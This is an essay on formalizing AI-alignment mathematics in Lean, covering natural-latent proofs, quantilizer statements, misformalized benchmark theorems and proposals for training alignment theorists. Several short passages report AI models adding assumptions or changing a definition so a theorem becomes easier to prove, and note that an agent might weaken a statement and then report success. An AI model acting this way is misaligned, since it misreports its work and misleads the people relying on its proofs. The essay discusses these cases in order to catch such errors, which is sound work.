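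A latent that never varies already has a total error of I(X; Y). If X and Y share one bit of information, the theorem with a constant of 1771 improves on that only when the stochastic errors add up to less than 1/1771 of a bit, or about 0.0006 bits. With a constant of 96 the threshold is about 0.01 bits, and with a constant of 2 it would be half a bit. Most real examples have errors well above 0.0006 bits, so the 1771 version is mainly valuable for showing that some constant exists.

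The numbers are also easy to compare wrongly, because Lorell's theorem adds the three errors while the 2025 proof bounded each separately. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their sum can be as large as 3ε, so 1,771 becomes 5,313. The same confusion had already come up in discussion of the counterexamples. Lorell couldn't reproduce the ratio of 9.77 that Gillen and Harwood had reported, because they had divided by the largest error and he had divided by the sum, which gives 3.39.

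The contribution with 698 also had a mismatch, because the new constant appeared in a separate theorem while the main theorems, which other people would import, still had 1771. An AI model that rebuilt the project noticed this. It also confirmed that the proof contained no `sorry` and used only Lean's three standard axioms.

### A reader who had already typed the theorem

Some readers were wary of the announcement. One thought it plausible that the AI had proved something other than what Lorell intended, which in their experience can happen even when a proof is short and readable. Another had seen AI models add assumptions to make a proof easier, as Claude did with the theorems on double rounding. Someone had two AI models review the file and reported that the models found nothing wrong. This is rather weak evidence because models can share blind spots.

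A reader gave a better answer. They had formalized the same conjecture before the announcement, without AI and without seeing Lorell's version. They wrote a little code that used Lorell's theorem to prove their own statement, then ran Comparator, the tool that checks a proof against a trusted statement. This gave them a Lean proof of a statement they had typed themselves, and they wrote that they did not need "to trust any AI output at all".

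The connecting code derives the reader's theorem from Lorell's, which proves that Lorell's is at least as strong. The derivation would almost certainly have failed if a stray assumption or a faulty definition had made his version weaker. This method would miss a mistake that both people had made independently, such as misreading the conjecture in the same way. But two people rarely make the same typing mistake in separate files, and this theorem uses standard notions such as entropy, which leave little room for a shared misunderstanding.

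Trainees could copy this with very little effort. Two of them could independently state the same conjecture in Lean, then try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. They would find any disagreement before either had worked on a proof for a month.

### Weak latents instead of strong ones

Another contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem from two observables to any number. In the message announcing the Lean proof, they wrote that they had looked at the definitions and statements and were happy with them, but also that they had just noticed the theorem was about the wrong kind of latent.

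With more than two observables, redundancy can mean that dropping any one of them loses no information about Λ or, more strongly, that any single observable is enough by itself. Wentworth and Lorell used the weaker condition in a March 2025 draft of their paper and the stronger one in the September version. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* had also adopted the stronger condition. The contributor wanted a bound for strong latents but had proved one for weak latents.

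A three-bit example shows the difference. Let X₁ and X₂ be fair coin tosses, and let X₃ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Let Λ be the pair (X₁, X₂). Any two of the three bits determine Λ, so it is an exact weak latent. It is not a strong latent, because any one bit alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about it. No other variable is a strong latent here either. The three bits are pairwise independent, so only a constant can be determined from each bit separately, and a constant does not account for the third bit's dependence on the other two.

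With two observables, the weak and strong conditions are identical, because dropping one observable leaves exactly one. Someone who knew the original theorem well could therefore read the generalized definition as the familiar one. The proof was valid and the statement was a sensible theorem, so Lean reported no error. The contributor later updated the project with bounds for both kinds of latent and everything in between.

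This slip is more worrying than an invented example because the contributor understood the subject, read the definitions before announcing the result, and still missed the error for a while. An example with three observables would have exposed it in a few minutes. Small tests like this are the best general defense against a wrong statement.

### A neater theorem that is false

The same contributor disliked that Lorell's theorem bounds the sum of the errors, because this allows Γ to be a worse mediator than Λ as long as the total stays within the limit. They would have preferred a theorem in which Γ explains the dependence between X and Y at least as well as Λ does, with redundancy errors larger by at most a constant factor.

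Another reader, who said the subject was above their head, posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10% of the time. X and Y share 0.531 bits of information. Let Λ reveal X with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. Since Λ is nearly always blank, it explains only 1% of the dependence, and its redundancy errors are tiny.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy errors, added (bits) |
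|---|---|---|
| Λ, which reveals X 1% of the time | 0.526 | 0.0047 |
| A constant | 0.531 | 0 |
| Γ = X | 0 | 0.469 |

The neater theorem requires a Γ with a mediation error of at most 0.526 bits. A constant Γ exceeds this limit by about 0.005 bits. Any other function of X and Y has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, 100 times those of Λ. If Λ reveals X only one time in a thousand, the factor is 1,000, so no fixed factor is large enough for every case.

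This is because a stochastic latent can mix two options, here "reveal X" and "reveal nothing", in any proportion, while a deterministic latent has to choose one. In Lorell's version with the sum, the constant's extra 0.005 bits of error cause no problem, so adding the errors is more than a convenience for the proof. The contributor agreed that the neater version is false and started on a weaker one.

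The counterexample also came from an AI system, but a reader can check it on paper using four probabilities and learn something about the theorem from it. Nobody has learned anything comparable from the 1771 proof.

### What the proof explains

One reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement had been so hard to prove. They suggested that the field might lack an intermediate theory in which the proof would be short, or that the conjecture might be unnatural. Lorell replied that he had no idea. He had not carefully gone over the proof's internals, which he called "both a cost and selling point" of using Lean. He would like a simpler proof, preferably one that shows how to construct Γ.

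That's why he cares about the constant. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on crude estimates that have little to do with why the theorem is true. A proof that comes close to 2 must use tighter estimates, so each step is more likely to reflect the structure of the problem. The researcher who gave up on Fable has promised to spend however long it takes to understand the proof if someone reaches a small constant.

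Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2025 that they expected the theorem to be foundational for basically all of their work on natural latents. The contributor who found the weak-for-strong slip has used a great many tokens on the problem, but not much of their own time, and doesn't consider the theorem particularly important compared with other parts of the research.

The wrong proof was probably more useful to a learner than the Lean proof. Gillen and Harwood had set out to get experience with proofs, and they learned when a second-order approximation fails and which simple latents to try first. They could not have learned either from a file that compiles but that its author hasn't read. The small case they nearly finished is still a good exercise for a trainee. They found a formula for the best stochastic latent when X and Y each have two equally likely values, and showed that no small change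 improves it, but they did not prove that no larger change does.

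## Checking that the formal statement says what was meant

The contributor who proved a theorem about weak natural latents instead of strong ones made a mistake in statement fidelity. Lean cannot check for this kind of mistake because the file contains only the formal statement, with no record of what the contributor meant.

A program can compare a formal statement with something else in writing. If that is a second formal statement, Lean can check a proof that the two are equivalent, but someone still has to decide whether the second one is right. If it is a paper, an AI model can read both and list the differences, but papers leave things out. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives Lean statements of the main results of 50 papers from that leading journal. In 7 of the papers, the printed theorem was false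 because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ without requiring ℓ to be at least 2, so it fails at ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is 0. A Lean statement that matched the text exactly would have been false too. Where the text was unclear, Browning and colleagues asked the papers' authors what they had meant.

### A theorem about quantilizers

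An AI system that always takes the action with the highest expected utility may do something disastrous if its utility function leaves out something people care about. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor shows that the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

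The proof is short. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, let c(a) be its cost, and let S be the set of top actions, whose base probabilities add up to q. The quantilizer picks each action in S with probability p(a)/q and never picks any other. Therefore

expected cost = (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a) over S ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a) over all actions = (1/q) · base cost

If every cost is nonnegative, the inequality holds because the second sum has an extra nonnegative term for each action outside S.

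Suppose there are 100 equally likely actions, q is 0.1, and one action costs 1,000 while the rest cost nothing. The base cost is 1,000/100 = 10, so the bound is 10/0.1 = 100. If the costly action is among the top ten, the quantilizer picks it one time in ten and the expected cost is exactly 100. Otherwise the expected cost is zero.

Without its proof, one way to type the theorem in Lean is this:

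```
variable {A : Type} [Fintype A] [DecidableEq A]

noncomputable def quantilizer (p : A → ℝ) (S : Finset A) (q : ℝ) (a : A) : ℝ :=
  if a ∈ S then p a / q else 0

theorem cost_bound (p c : A → ℝ) (S : Finset A) (q : ℝ)
    (hp : ∀ a, 0 ≤ p a) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) (hq : 0 < q) :
    ∑ a, quantilizer p S q a * c a ≤ (∑ a, p a * c a) / q
```

The first line declares A, the type of actions, to be finite. The definition gives the quantilizer's probability of picking action a. The three assumptions are that no base probability is negative, no cost is negative, and q is positive.

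This definition differs from Taylor's idea because it doesn't mention utility, so S can be any set of actions, including the ten worst. The inequality holds for those too, which makes the theorem more general than it needs to be. That is harmless unless someone assumes from the name `quantilizer` that the definition matches Taylor's and uses it for something else.

### Three ways to misstate it

Suppose the learner forgets `hc`, the assumption that costs are not negative. The proof then gets stuck on the actions outside S, where the goal state, after some tidying, looks like this:

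```
h : a ∉ S
⊢ 0 ≤ p a * c a / q
```

The theorem is now false, so no sequence of tactics will close this goal. If the action that costs 1,000 stays in the top ten and one action outside the top ten has a cost of −1,000, meaning a large hidden benefit, the base cost falls to zero and so does the bound, but the quantilizer's expected cost is still 100.

This is the best kind of mistake to make in Lean, because the learner cannot finish the proof and the stuck goal shows why. The assumption matters only for actions that the quantilizer gives up. If one of them would have done a great deal of good that the utility function doesn't count, giving it up is a loss. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the similar point that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, the possible losses of any quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 are unbounded.

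A second learner wants to cover infinitely many actions, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and assumes that all of them are equally likely. No such distribution exists, though the assumption sounds harmless because people talk casually about "a random whole number". The probabilities must sum to 1, but if they are all equal, they sum to zero when each is zero and to infinity when each is positive, however small. Because the assumptions contradict each other, Lean accepts a proof of the cost bound, and would also accept a proof that every quantilizer has zero cost. The theorem is vacuous, meaning that its assumptions can never all hold.

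Vacuous theorems also appear in published work. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems for testing AI provers. To make N the smallest period of a sequence, the formal statement assumed that no smaller number is a period. But the smaller numbers included 0, and shifting any sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption.

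The third mistake looks like an improvement. The proof of `cost_bound` needs only that q is not negative, so a learner who has heard that Mathlib's reviewers like weak assumptions might replace `0 < q` with `0 ≤ q`. Lean still accepts the theorem. But Lean defines division by zero as zero, so at q = 0 the quantilizer gives every action a probability of zero, and both sides of the inequality are 0.

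The theorem isn't vacuous, since its assumptions also hold for q = 0.1, but the new case, q = 0, is misleading. In the pen-and-paper version, the bound rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000 times the base cost as q shrinks, so the guarantee weakens as the quantilizer gets closer to always taking the best action. Someone who reads q = 0 as "always take the best action" would conclude from the Lean version that doing so has zero cost, which is the opposite of Taylor's warning.

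### How often experts get it wrong

Browning and colleagues wrote their 50 statements by hand over ten months. Several of them had formalized mathematics before, and they reviewed each statement for edge cases and missing assumptions. They then had AI models audit the files three times, twice with Claude Fable 5 and once with GPT-5.6. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the statements.

The sample is small, and its results are probably better than a trainee could expect. For 36 of the 50 papers, Mathlib already had every definition the statement needed, whereas a trainee in alignment theory has to write many of the definitions.

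Other collections have had similar trouble:

| Collection of Lean statements | Size | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals* theorems, written by hand | 50 | 11 wrong statements |
| miniF2F, school competition problems | 488 | 16 statements that cannot be proved, and others that are too easy |
| FormalMath, school and undergraduate problems | 5,560 | 141 faults that a program could prove, including 55 counterexamples |
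| Formal Conjectures, mostly research problems | 3,604 in October 2026 | 511 corrections |

The miniF2F figure comes from *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), which lists missing brackets and wrong Mathlib functions among the causes. The FormalMath row is from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, and the count of corrections to Formal Conjectures is from Browning and colleagues. These figures can't be compared as rates. A program can prove that a statement is false or vacuous, but not that a true statement differs from what was meant, so the FormalMath figure must be too low. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report 398 proven faults across five benchmarks, but half of those are axioms in a single dataset, and they count several versions of the same benchmark separately.

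Google DeepMind started the Formal Conjectures collection to give AI systems open problems to work on. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts its misformalized statements by the cause of the error. In some, the source was clear and the person or program translating it made a mistake. In others, the source was itself wrong or left something for the reader to fill in. Of 291 corrected statements, at least 83% had translation mistakes. Forgetting `hc` would be a mistake of this kind. The q = 0 problem is closer to an underspecified source, because a mathematician writing "the top fraction q" would rarely say that q isn't zero.

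A false statement also wastes the time of whoever tries to prove it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave 20 faulty problems to two AI provers, which solved none. After corrections, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

### Erdős Problem 124

On November 30, 2025, news spread that Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, had proved an open problem of Paul Erdős in Lean. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), Buzzard's first response was that someone who knew the problem should confirm the formal statement was correct.

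The problem concerns numbers whose digits in a given base are all 0 or 1. In base 3, these are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on. Suppose the fractions 1/(base − 1) for several bases add up to at least 1, as they do for bases 3, 4 and 7, where 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is then a sum of such numbers, one from each base.

The problem has two versions. In the easier one, the numbers may end in 0 or 1. In the harder one, each number must end in 0 in its own base, which rules out the number 1, and the bases must have no common factor. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, confirmed that Aristotle had solved the easier version and that its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one. The proof was short, and he put the problem at the level of a mathematics competition. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the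 problem's page in the Formal Conjectures documentation, now lists both versions, with a solution credited only for the easier one.

An AI system did prove an easier statement than the one in the original paper, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call it a misformalization that exploited a weaker statement than Erdős intended. According to Bloom, Erdős posed the harder version with three coauthors in a 1996 paper, but the easier one appears under his name alone in two problem collections from 1997. Bloom speculates that Erdős may have miswritten it there, but also points out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy solution, so its four authors may have overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996, so we can't ask him which version he intended. The formal statement did contain a mistake, an unintended extra assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

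A later case is clearer because the person who posed the problem was available. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on the mathematician Ben Green's question of whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The team had found a counterexample for those numerically, and the agent proved it correct, so the answer to Green's intended question is no.

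The same agent also exposed an ambiguity in two other Erdős problems. Their informal statements used "density", which has several technical meanings, and the agent found proofs using one of these meanings. The statements now specify "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the agent has solved both revised versions.

### Can a formal proof correspond to an informal one?

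Many mathematicians hold that an ordinary written proof is correct if a formal proof corresponds to it. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) raises a related philosophical worry about what "corresponds" means. It must mean more than that the theorem has a formal proof, because a true theorem can have an incorrect written proof. For example, Lorell's Lean proof shows that the conjecture about natural latents is true, but the 2025 argument for it is still wrong.

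DeDeo and Duede therefore set two conditions. The formal statement must adequately represent the informal theorem, and the formal proof must track the informal one, so that each informal step matches some part of the formal proof. They argue that neither condition can be proved. People gather evidence for both, as they do for a scientific claim, until gathering more no longer seems worth the effort.

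In their best example, an early formalization of quadratic reciprocity (a classical theorem about prime numbers) in the proof assistant Isabelle followed the informal proof correctly. But its definition of "prime" was so restrictive that no number satisfied it, which made the theorem vacuous.

Their example of tracking, a familiar proof that there is no largest prime, is less convincing. The proof assumes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the numbers up to N together and adds 1 to get M. No number from 2 to N divides M, "therefore M is prime", and M is larger than N, which is a contradiction. DeDeo and Duede say the proof fails at "therefore". That step does fail for N in general, since N = 5 gives M = 121, which is 11 × 11. But the proof has assumed that every prime is at most N, so if M were not prime, it would have a prime factor no larger than N, and no such number divides it.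 M is therefore prime, and a Lean user could prove this step as long as the assumption is still in the goal state. The disagreement is about which assumptions apply at that step, and typing it into Lean would settle the matter.

They also think that representation is usually easier to judge than tracking, because a person can read a formal statement aloud but may not understand the output of a powerful tactic. That is probably true, but the 11 mistakes in the *Annals* statements show that judging representation still isn't easy, even for professionals looking for exactly this kind of fault.

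Their main conclusion still holds despite these objections. Lean can prove with certainty that the quantilizer's probabilities add up to 1, or that two definitions are equivalent. Concluding from a handful of such results that the formal statement says what Taylor meant is a judgment, which a learner can make better informed but not certain.

How closely a Lean proof needs to follow the written argument depends on what the learner wants to know. In *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026), a library of formalized papers on economics and computation, AI models write the Lean code and people check only the definitions and theorem statements from each paper. That is enough to find out whether a theorem is true. A trainee who wants to know whether their own argument works also has to compare its steps with those of the Lean proof.

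### Tests a learner can apply

The easiest test is to prove a sanity-check lemma. For the quantilizer, the obvious lemma is that its probabilities add up to 1. A learner who tries to prove this for every q ≥ 0 will get stuck at q = 0, where they add up to 0. The learner will also discover that the base probabilities of the actions in S have to add up to q, which `cost_bound` never requires. For example, if two actions each have base probability 1/2 and q is 0.1, putting the better one in S gives it a "probability" of 5. Taylor's quantilizer would take only part of that action's base probability, which the Lean definition cannot do.

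But the lemma also holds if S contains the ten worst actions instead of the ten best. The learner needs an example with utilities to notice this. In the case with 100 actions, the best action should have probability 0.1 and the worst should have probability 0. When the learner tries to state this in Lean, they will see that the definition doesn't include utility.

Examples that should fail the definition are just as useful. A system that always takes the best action is not a quantilizer with q = 0.1, because it gives that action a probability of 1 instead of 0.1. If the best action is the one that costs 1,000, the system's expected cost is 1,000, which is ten times the bound. A definition loose enough to include this system would make the theorem false.

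Both kinds of test cover only the cases that someone thinks of. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Gemini to translate 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, their agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms. This is sensible, but different sequences can start the same way. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but the maximum for six points is 31, not 32. Hariharan, of the Sphere Packing Project, told DeDeo and Duede that with definitions, sometimes "things don't get caught till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

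Formal Conjectures relies heavily on such tests. Its 2,144 test statements and 608 basic results about new definitions make up more than a third of the collection.

The learner can rule out a vacuous theorem by giving one example and proving that it meets all the assumptions. For `cost_bound`, the 100 actions are such an example. The learner who assumed a uniform distribution over all the natural numbers will not find one, and should work out why before trying to prove anything else.

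Choosing the easiest example can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the learner wants to assume that costs have some upper limit, but types "for every ε > 0, all costs are at most ε" instead of "there is an ε". Together with `hc`, this forces every cost to be zero. An example in which nothing costs anything satisfies the assumptions, so the test passes, although the theorem no longer covers any action that could do harm. An example that included the action that costs 1,000 would have failed. Checking satisfiability also doesn't catch the q = 0 case, because the assumptions hold for other values of q.

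A second formalization by someone else takes more work but reveals different mistakes. Another trainee might define a quantilizer as any distribution that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The cost bound follows from this too, so both versions of the theorem would pass Lean's check. But an attempt to prove the definitions equivalent would fail, because the base distribution satisfies the second one without favoring good actions. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that a quantilizer gets the highest expected utility of any strategy within this limit. If the second trainee adds the requirement that the distribution maximize expected utility within the limit, the two definitions match, apart from ties.

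Two people can still share a misunderstanding. Taylor's bound is for a single decision, and MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose that a disaster requires one particular top-ten action today and another tomorrow. The chance of this is 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution and 1 in 100 under the quantilizer, so the expected harm is 100 times as high, rather than the 10 times that the bound allows for one decision. If both trainees formalized a single decision but their argument was about a system that runs every day, they could prove their versions equivalent and both be wrong, and Comparator would not catch the mistake either.

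AI models can help with all of this. Browning and colleagues prompted a model to test special cases and to look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof, which would suggest a faulty statement. An AI prover would probably find the contradiction in the uniform distribution quickly, and a counterexample to the theorem without `hc`. It would be less help with q = 0, where the theorem is true and has an ordinary proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a simpler program that flags any division unless it can prove that the denominator isn't zero. That should catch q = 0, but it would also raise many false alarms.

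Their tests of AI reviewers also produced false alarms. They used 92 problems and already knew the faults in many of them. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were right. Newer models are surely better. A learner can treat the warnings as a list of places to look, but checking three false ones for every real one takes time, and a beginner may "fix" a correct statement.

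Garg uses back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean statement into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compares the result with the original. This is good for spotting a missing assumption or a swapped quantifier. It may well miss Lean's conventions, because `p a / q` translates naturally as p(a)/q, which doesn't show what happens when q is zero. Garg also warns that the checking models may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the Lean code.

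Some courses train this skill by marking students' formal statements against a hidden reference answer. Edukera, a teaching website built on Coq, has exercises in turning sentences into logical formulas. Courses on software specification use Alloy, a language for describing how a system should behave, in a similar way. A student might formalize "no deleted file is shared", and the program then looks for a small example on which the student's version and the teacher's disagree. The example shows what is wrong without revealing the answer. Alloy searches only up to a fixed size, so it can miss disagreements that appear only in larger examples.

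This kind of exercise needs a mentor who already has the right formal statement, so it can't check a new theorem, but it could be used for practice with known ones. The mentor could give a trainee Taylor's verbal description of a quantilizer and ask them to define it in Lean. The mentor would then reveal a Lean definition kept hidden until that point and ask the trainee to prove that the two definitions are equivalent. To write their definition, the trainee would probably have to decide what happens at q = 0, how to handle ties, and how to treat an action when only part of its probability falls within the top q fraction.

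## Lean in the training of alignment theorists: proposals and objections

An exercise like that would probably be new to students on the Iliad Intensive, a full-time course in alignment theory that first ran in London in April 2026. Its organizer, Iliad, is an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in AI alignment, and it accepted 16 of the 40 applicants for the April course. It looks mainly for mathematical expertise, usually a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. But when someone who had taken calculus and probability and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis asked whether that was enough, Iliad replied that it probably would have been in April. In its autumn announcement, Iliad (2026) scheduled four more Intensives between August and November and planned to choose students by "estimated mathematical strength".

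### A month on the Intensive

In *What is the Iliad Intensive?*, Iliad describes a four-week course that runs from ten to six, five days a week, with about six and a half hours of learning a day. Students get $5,000 for travel and housing. Each day has its own topic, such as natural latents, debate or agent foundations, and combines lectures, reading and discussion with exercises that students do alone or in pairs. On the day about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, students could choose between coding and a sheet of proofs.

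The mathematical exercises come with written solutions. These are very useful to a student who is stuck, but less useful to one who has found a different proof and wants to know whether it is valid. That student has to ask a partner or a teacher. Iliad's list of session types does not include marking written proofs, and when Iliad released the course materials, it admitted that the teaching had not always been as good as it wanted. Individual mentoring is offered in a separate research program, the Iliad Fellowship. Iliad (2026) added three Fellowship groups for late 2026, lasting 11 to 14 weeks, but getting in is hard without either substantial mathematical research or good performance in the Intensive.

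None of Iliad's module summaries mentions Lean or any other proof assistant. The day on debate covers proof checkers as a topic in complexity theory. Students learn that a program can check a formal proof one small step at a time, and that debate is meant to do something similar for questions that need human judgment. The summaries don't indicate that students have their own proofs checked this way.

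The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a graduate course in Toronto, lists Iliad's curriculum as suggested reading and covers formal verification in one of its twelve weeks. The institute teaches Lean in a different course. A student could take both, but would have to work out how they connect without guidance.

### A proposal to formalize AI safety mathematics

*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* is a 2026 funding request on Manifund, a site where donors back individual projects. The project would produce material that such courses could use. The applicant, a mathematician with some Lean experience who has completed MATS, would work alone on results by Wentworth, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy, the research group LawZero and MIRI, whose older work includes quantilizers.

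For each result, the applicant would first write a short article in ordinary mathematical language, containing only the definitions, the theorem or conjecture, and a few notes on any differences from the source. They would then type the same content into a Lean target file by hand, add some sanity-check lemmas, and put `sorry` in place of the proofs. AI systems would write most of the proofs in a separate solution file, and Comparator would check that the solution proves the statements in the target.

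A passage from Iliad's materials shows how much thought a target file can take. It considers an agent with circular preferences, which would willingly swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C. If each swap costs a little, an opponent can keep trading with the agent until it is worse off than when it started. The passage concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, which gives every option a number. A commenter was surprised to see this claim and pointed to an earlier post that disputes it.

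A trainee's first attempt at a formal statement might be:

```
theorem utility_exists {X : Type} [Fintype X] (P : X → X → Prop)
    (noCycle : ∀ a, ¬ Relation.TransGen P a a) :
    ∃ u : X → ℝ, ∀ a b, P a b ↔ u b < u a := by
  sorry
```

Here `P a b` means that the agent prefers `a` to `b`, and `noCycle` rules out any chain of preferences that leads from an option back to itself. The last line is the claim that some function `u` assigns a higher number to `a` than to `b` exactly when the agent prefers `a` to `b`.

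The theorem is false. Suppose the agent prefers a vacation with a free drink to the same vacation without one, but has no preference between either vacation and a new bicycle. These preferences contain no cycle. But the bicycle must have the same number as each vacation, so the two vacations must have the same number, even though the agent prefers one of them.

Replacing `↔` with `→` makes the theorem true. The trainee can number each option by counting the options below it in at least one chain of preferences. The vacation with the drink gets 1 and the other two options get 0. However, these numbers rank the vacation with the drink above the bicycle, even though the agent doesn't prefer it to the bicycle, so the new theorem is much weaker than the old one.

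Even this version leaves out the trades. The agent might swap the better vacation for the bicycle and then the bicycle for the worse vacation, and so lose the drink without ever having a cycle. It could avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse. To state the passage's claim properly, the trainee would have to define a trade, decide what the agent can remember, and say what "behave as if" means. (Iliad's module on idealized agency does discuss what happens when one drops some of the usual assumptions about preferences.)

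### Why a person should write the statements

The applicant expects AI systems to become very good at formal proofs, but is less sure that people can trust them to formalize statements faithfully. They have seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. In the example, an agent that could not prove the two-way version might change one arrow and report success. If the trainee had written the target file, Comparator would reject the solution because the statements would not match. If the agent had written both files, the statements would match and Comparator would accept the wrong theorem.

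The applicant doesn't say how often this happened, but the student with the paper on double rounding had a similar problem when Claude added assumptions to theorems. It seems wise to prevent the agent from editing the target file. Writing that file without any help from AI is harder to justify, since people also make mistakes, as the handwritten *Annals* statements show. A trainee could write the statement first and then ask a model to look for errors in it.

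One risky part of the plan is that the applicant might leave some definitions as `sorry` if other theorems and lemmas in the file determine their meaning well enough. An AI system would then supply the definitions, and could choose any that satisfy those theorems and lemmas. Unless only the intended definitions satisfy them, the AI system regains some of the freedom that the target file takes away.

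The minimum budget is $7,000 for two months and the maximum is $30,000 for six. In the smaller version, $3,000 a month would go to salary and only $200 to AI. On July 28, 2026, the project had no bids. The proposal's later ideas include testing how well people spot deliberately misleading formalizations and paying bounties for proofs that pass Comparator. The first would make a good class exercise, since a teacher could plant the one-way arrow in a file and see which students notice it.

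### What supporters expect trainees to gain

Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford, makes the broader case for having people check statements instead of proofs. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) describes a colleague's worry about students who use AI, feel sure they have found something, and can neither explain it nor catch the errors. Miranda proposes that Lean check the proof while a person checks that the formal statement is right. The statement can be far shorter than the proof, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. The person still has to understand the definitions and assumptions, and Miranda warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

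This could save a lot of time for a mentor with one hour a week. The theorem about natural latents takes one line to state once the reader knows what entropy is. But unlike Fermat's theorem, which involves only whole numbers, a theorem about agents may need several pages of new definitions, and the mentor has to read all of them. The Manifund applicant likewise recommends writing statements by hand only where they are short compared with the proofs.

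Supporters also hope that errors in proofs will be found sooner than the one in the 2025 natural latents proof was. But this requires trainees to formalize their own arguments, because an AI system that fills in the solution file may find a completely different proof. A course that wants both benefits should ask students to type the main steps of their own proof as lemmas and let AI fill in only the gaps between them.

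A third reason to learn Lean is that more and more theorists will supervise AI systems that write mathematics. Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp* describes a project, planned for August to November 2026, that trains people to do this. The team studies attention heads, the components that let a language model combine information from different parts of a text. Its first question is how many heads a model needs to represent a given rule with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer. AI agents propose theorems and prove them in Lean, while people set the direction and suggest useful abstractions.

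The project has received $17,800 from one funder and $1,920 from another, and plans to train six early-career researchers. Its leader, Karthik, sensibly argues for using Lean because mistakes in long AI-written derivations are easy to miss. If the project fails, he thinks the most likely cause will be that the problem is too hard for current systems, or that the agents need so much expert steering that they save no work. The trainees may learn a good deal from doing that steering, but the plan doesn't test what they learn, so it won't show whether Lean made them better theorists.

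### Too few good definitions

The applicant who wants to formalize AI safety research concedes the most serious objection, that theoretical AI safety currently needs good definitions and conjectures more than proofs. Researchers would like to prove that an AI system is safe, but don't have a good mathematical definition of "safe". The applicant still sees value in building the skills and infrastructure before AI systems become more capable.

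Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, sees the field in a similar way. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that "we don't have the right ideas yet". He thinks this suits mathematicians, who are used to working on problems without knowing the answers.

Quinn Dougherty is more critical, after four years of working with proof assistants and several failed attempts to solve alignment. Dougherty's *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment strategy is based on formal proof* argues that the gap between the world and a specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the software. A perfect proof about the wrong specification only creates false confidence. It adds that today's specification languages cannot express what people care about, such as whether an AI system is deceptive.

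Those arguments are about proving that AI systems are safe, a much more ambitious use of proof assistants than training people. A commenter also asked whether formalizing the main alignment proposals and their assumptions could help people understand the field. Dougherty thought it unlikely that such "executable textbooks" would teach the hard or important parts of alignment research, because formal methods take assumptions as given.

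The commenter replied by suggesting a good exercise, which is to make a table with a row for each proposal and a column for each assumption, and then try to replace the least believable assumptions with more realistic ones. For the debate theorem, one column would hold the assumption that human judges behave like the random oracle. Lean would help with part of this, since if a proof still works after someone deletes an assumption, the assumption wasn't needed. A person has to decide which of the remaining assumptions are believable.

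The preference example similarly suggests that Lean is more useful for rejecting a bad definition than for finding a good one. A counterexample shows the trainee that ruling out cycles is not enough, but it doesn't supply the idea of an agent that remembers what it gave up. Rejecting a bad definition still helps a beginner, who may otherwise spend months building on it.

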